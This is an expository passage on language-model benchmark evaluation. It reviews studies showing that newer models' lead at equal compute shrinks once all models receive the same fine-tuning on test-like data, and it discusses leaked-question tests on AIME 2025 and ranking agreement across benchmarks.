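Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with published token counts, from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 70B. They split the models into old and new at November 2023 because technical reports began to mention test-like training data around then. Of these models, 34 date from before that month, two from November 2023 and 20 from 2024. Moving the cutoff to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the conclusions.

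They fitted accuracy, A, with

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is pretraining compute and r is the chance level. For older models, accuracy stays at chance until log compute reaches c, then rises in a straight line with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

Next they fine-tuned every model for three passes over the same data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems, or 200 million tokens. Three passes over the mathematics data add only 0.03% to the two trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

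Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found these gaps between newer and older models:

| Benchmark | Gap before tuning | Gap after tuning | R² before | R² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.943 | 0.989 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.901 | 0.958 |

Neither of the remaining gaps is statistically significant. The unexplained share of the variance fell from 5.7% to 1.1% on MMLU and from 9.9% to 4.2% on GSM8K. The fit relied on both θ and compute before tuning, but afterwards θ was close to zero, so the fit relied almost entirely on compute. The R² values are high partly because the models' compute spans a 6,700-fold range.

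Many older models rose from chance by more than ten points after the tuning, while newer ones improved little. The tuning settings may have happened to suit the older models, so the team picked the best learning rate for each newer model on MMLU without changing the older models' settings. That moved the newer models from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead.

### Recreating the lead in older models

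The team also tried to reproduce the newer models' lead by fine-tuning copies of the older models that had at least 7 × 10²¹ FLOP of pretraining. The tuned copies beat the untuned older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Another round of tuning for both groups cut the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

The strongest evidence against leaked questions comes from changing the question format. The standard versions of ARC and HellaSwag compare answer probabilities without showing the model any options, while MMLU lists the options and asks for a letter. The team ran ARC and HellaSwag both ways:

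| Benchmark | Gap without options shown | Gap with lettered options | Gap with lettered options, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

The reverse change, hiding the answer options on MMLU, shrank the gap to only 0.8 points. A model that had memorized the questions should do well in either format, so the newer models were probably better at answering lettered questions, not more knowledgeable. A model could instead have memorized the correct letters, which would help only in the lettered format, but then tuning on other questions shouldn't have removed so much of its lead.

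### Sudden jumps move to smaller models

Before tuning, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 10²² FLOP and then improved quickly. The jump gradually disappeared as the team gave them more practice:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of a straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.632 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.804 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.913 |
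| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.950 |

With 64,000 questions, scores began to rise at about 1/23 of the original compute, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M instead of Pythia 6.9B. GSM8K showed a similar change. MMLU scores still jumped under the Brier score, a smoother scoring method that depends on the probabilities a model gives to the answers and not just on its top choice.

The flat stretch at the bottom of a pooled curve can therefore include small models that have learned some of the material but can't yet handle the question format. A researcher who tunes small models before testing them may find a usable trend where their untuned scores are no better than chance.

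Tuning also brought model families closer together. Before tuning, Qwen1.5 was ahead of Llama 2 at equal compute, and every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU. After it, all three families followed much the same trend. Ruan and colleagues had attributed such differences to families converting compute into capability at different rates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the rates may differ mainly because some families trained on more test-like material.

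### Harder benchmarks keep some of the lead

The team tested the same tuned models on five newer benchmarks, without preparing new practice material. Newer models had led on all five before tuning. After tuning, their lead fell to 0.2 points or less on GPQA and MuSR. It fell by 40% on BIG-Bench Hard, to 1.5 points, and was no longer significant. The lead remained significant on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by 19% to 2.4 points, and on MATH Level 5, where it fell by a third.

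Hugging Face had picked GPQA and MuSR for its leaderboard partly because leaks seemed unlikely, since GPQA restricts access to its questions and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both benchmarks until every model had the same preparation for the test. Leaked questions can't easily explain this pattern.

Poorly matched practice questions may explain part of the lead that remained on other benchmarks. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the team reduced MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the lead after tuning fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. MATH Level 5 contains far more mathematical typesetting than the practice questions did. The lead on MATH Level 5 could also be real progress, since the best scores at fixed compute kept rising in later leaderboard data.

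### Rankings that agree across benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, asked whether equal preparation would also make model rankings agree across benchmarks. They used 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They tuned each model separately on the training data of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 tuned models.

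Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. After tuning, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If we ignore ties, this means two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to 88%, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had been an outlier, but its average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

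The first principal component (PC-1), which rises with pretraining compute, also explained more of the variance in scores, at 86% instead of 70%, and 93% instead of 74% among Qwen models alone. Some of the secondary capabilities that earlier studies found may therefore reflect which tests each developer's data happened to resemble.

One result suggests that the tuning itself did not create this agreement. Before any tuning, the researchers ranked the base models by how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. These rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning, with an average τ of 0.78.

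The setup still favours agreement in other ways. The team dropped six benchmarks on which tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes them easier to rank.

### Looking for leaked AIME questions

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of most closed models, so they have to look for signs of leaked test questions in the scores. AIME 2025, a competition mathematics exam, is useful for this because models released before February 2025 couldn't have trained on its questions. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the capability boundaries, compared models' scores on it with their scores on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems.

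Suppose accuracy on each test follows a sigmoid from 0 to 1 in log compute, z. Then

logit(AIME) = a₁ + b₁z

logit(MATH-500) = a₂ + b₂z

Solving the second equation for z and substituting it into the first gives

logit(AIME) = (a₁ − a₂b₁/b₂) + (b₁/b₂)·logit(MATH-500)

Compute has dropped out, so the test works even for models with no compute figure. The team fitted this line with one extra term:

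logit(AIME) = α + β·logit(MATH-500) + γP

P is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. MATH-500 is older than all the models, so leaks from it could have helped any of them. Leaks from AIME 2025 could have helped only the later ones, which would make γ positive.

Among the 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range both groups covered, the estimate of γ was positive, but the p-value was 0.15. If the true shift were zero, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 15% of the time, which is too often for this estimate to count as evidence of leaks.

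The non-significant result is also far from evidence that no AIME questions leaked. If this was an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% interval runs from a small negative shift to one about 2.4 times the estimate. Even if the true shift equaled the estimate, a study with this much noise would find a significant result only about 30% of the time. Leaks that affected only a few models would be even harder to detect in an average. And if later models had also seen more MATH-500 questions, their inflated MATH-500 scores would raise their expected AIME scores and hide some of the shift.

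A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because many later models had extra reinforcement learning on competition problems, which could raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores without any leak.

Developers can check their own data more directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from AIME 2025 and MATH-500, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning. This can catch copied or reworded questions, but it doesn't measure how much a model has practised on the same kind of problem.

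### What equal tuning can hide

Fine-tuning may teach older models something that newer ones had already learned, in which case the newer models' original lead was real even though tuning removed it. This is a bigger concern for GSM8K than for MMLU, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably improves a model's mathematics as well as its familiarity with the format. The MMLU practice set is much smaller and comes from other tests, so it is unlikely to teach much of the knowledge MMLU covers. The small gap on MMLU without options also suggests this.

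In a separate analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated that the part of the newer models' lead not due to practice was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. These figures are also compatible with a real, general improvement of about 1 point on MMLU or 6 on GSM8K.

Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B at roughly equal training compute, but after the Chinchilla correction it has only about half as much compute. If the correction is right, something else about Meta's training must have improved.

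Some differences between models remain after equal preparation. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared models without a separate training set. They used reinforcement learning, first on one question with a known answer and then on the benchmark's own questions, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a reported average advantage of about 27% over the base model, and almost all of it disappeared after this preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent lead.

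In the same study, Wang and Heckel tuned a smaller Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on which dataset the examples came from. Two teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the gap if they used different datasets, even if each team prepared all its models in the same way.

These experiments need models that researchers can fine-tune, which rules out most closed ones, and many newer benchmarks have no training set to fine-tune on. Of the 56 models, Llama 2 70B used the most training compute, about 1/45 as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and the newest models date from June 2024. Equal preparation might shrink the leads of today's frontier models just as much, but these experiments didn't test that.
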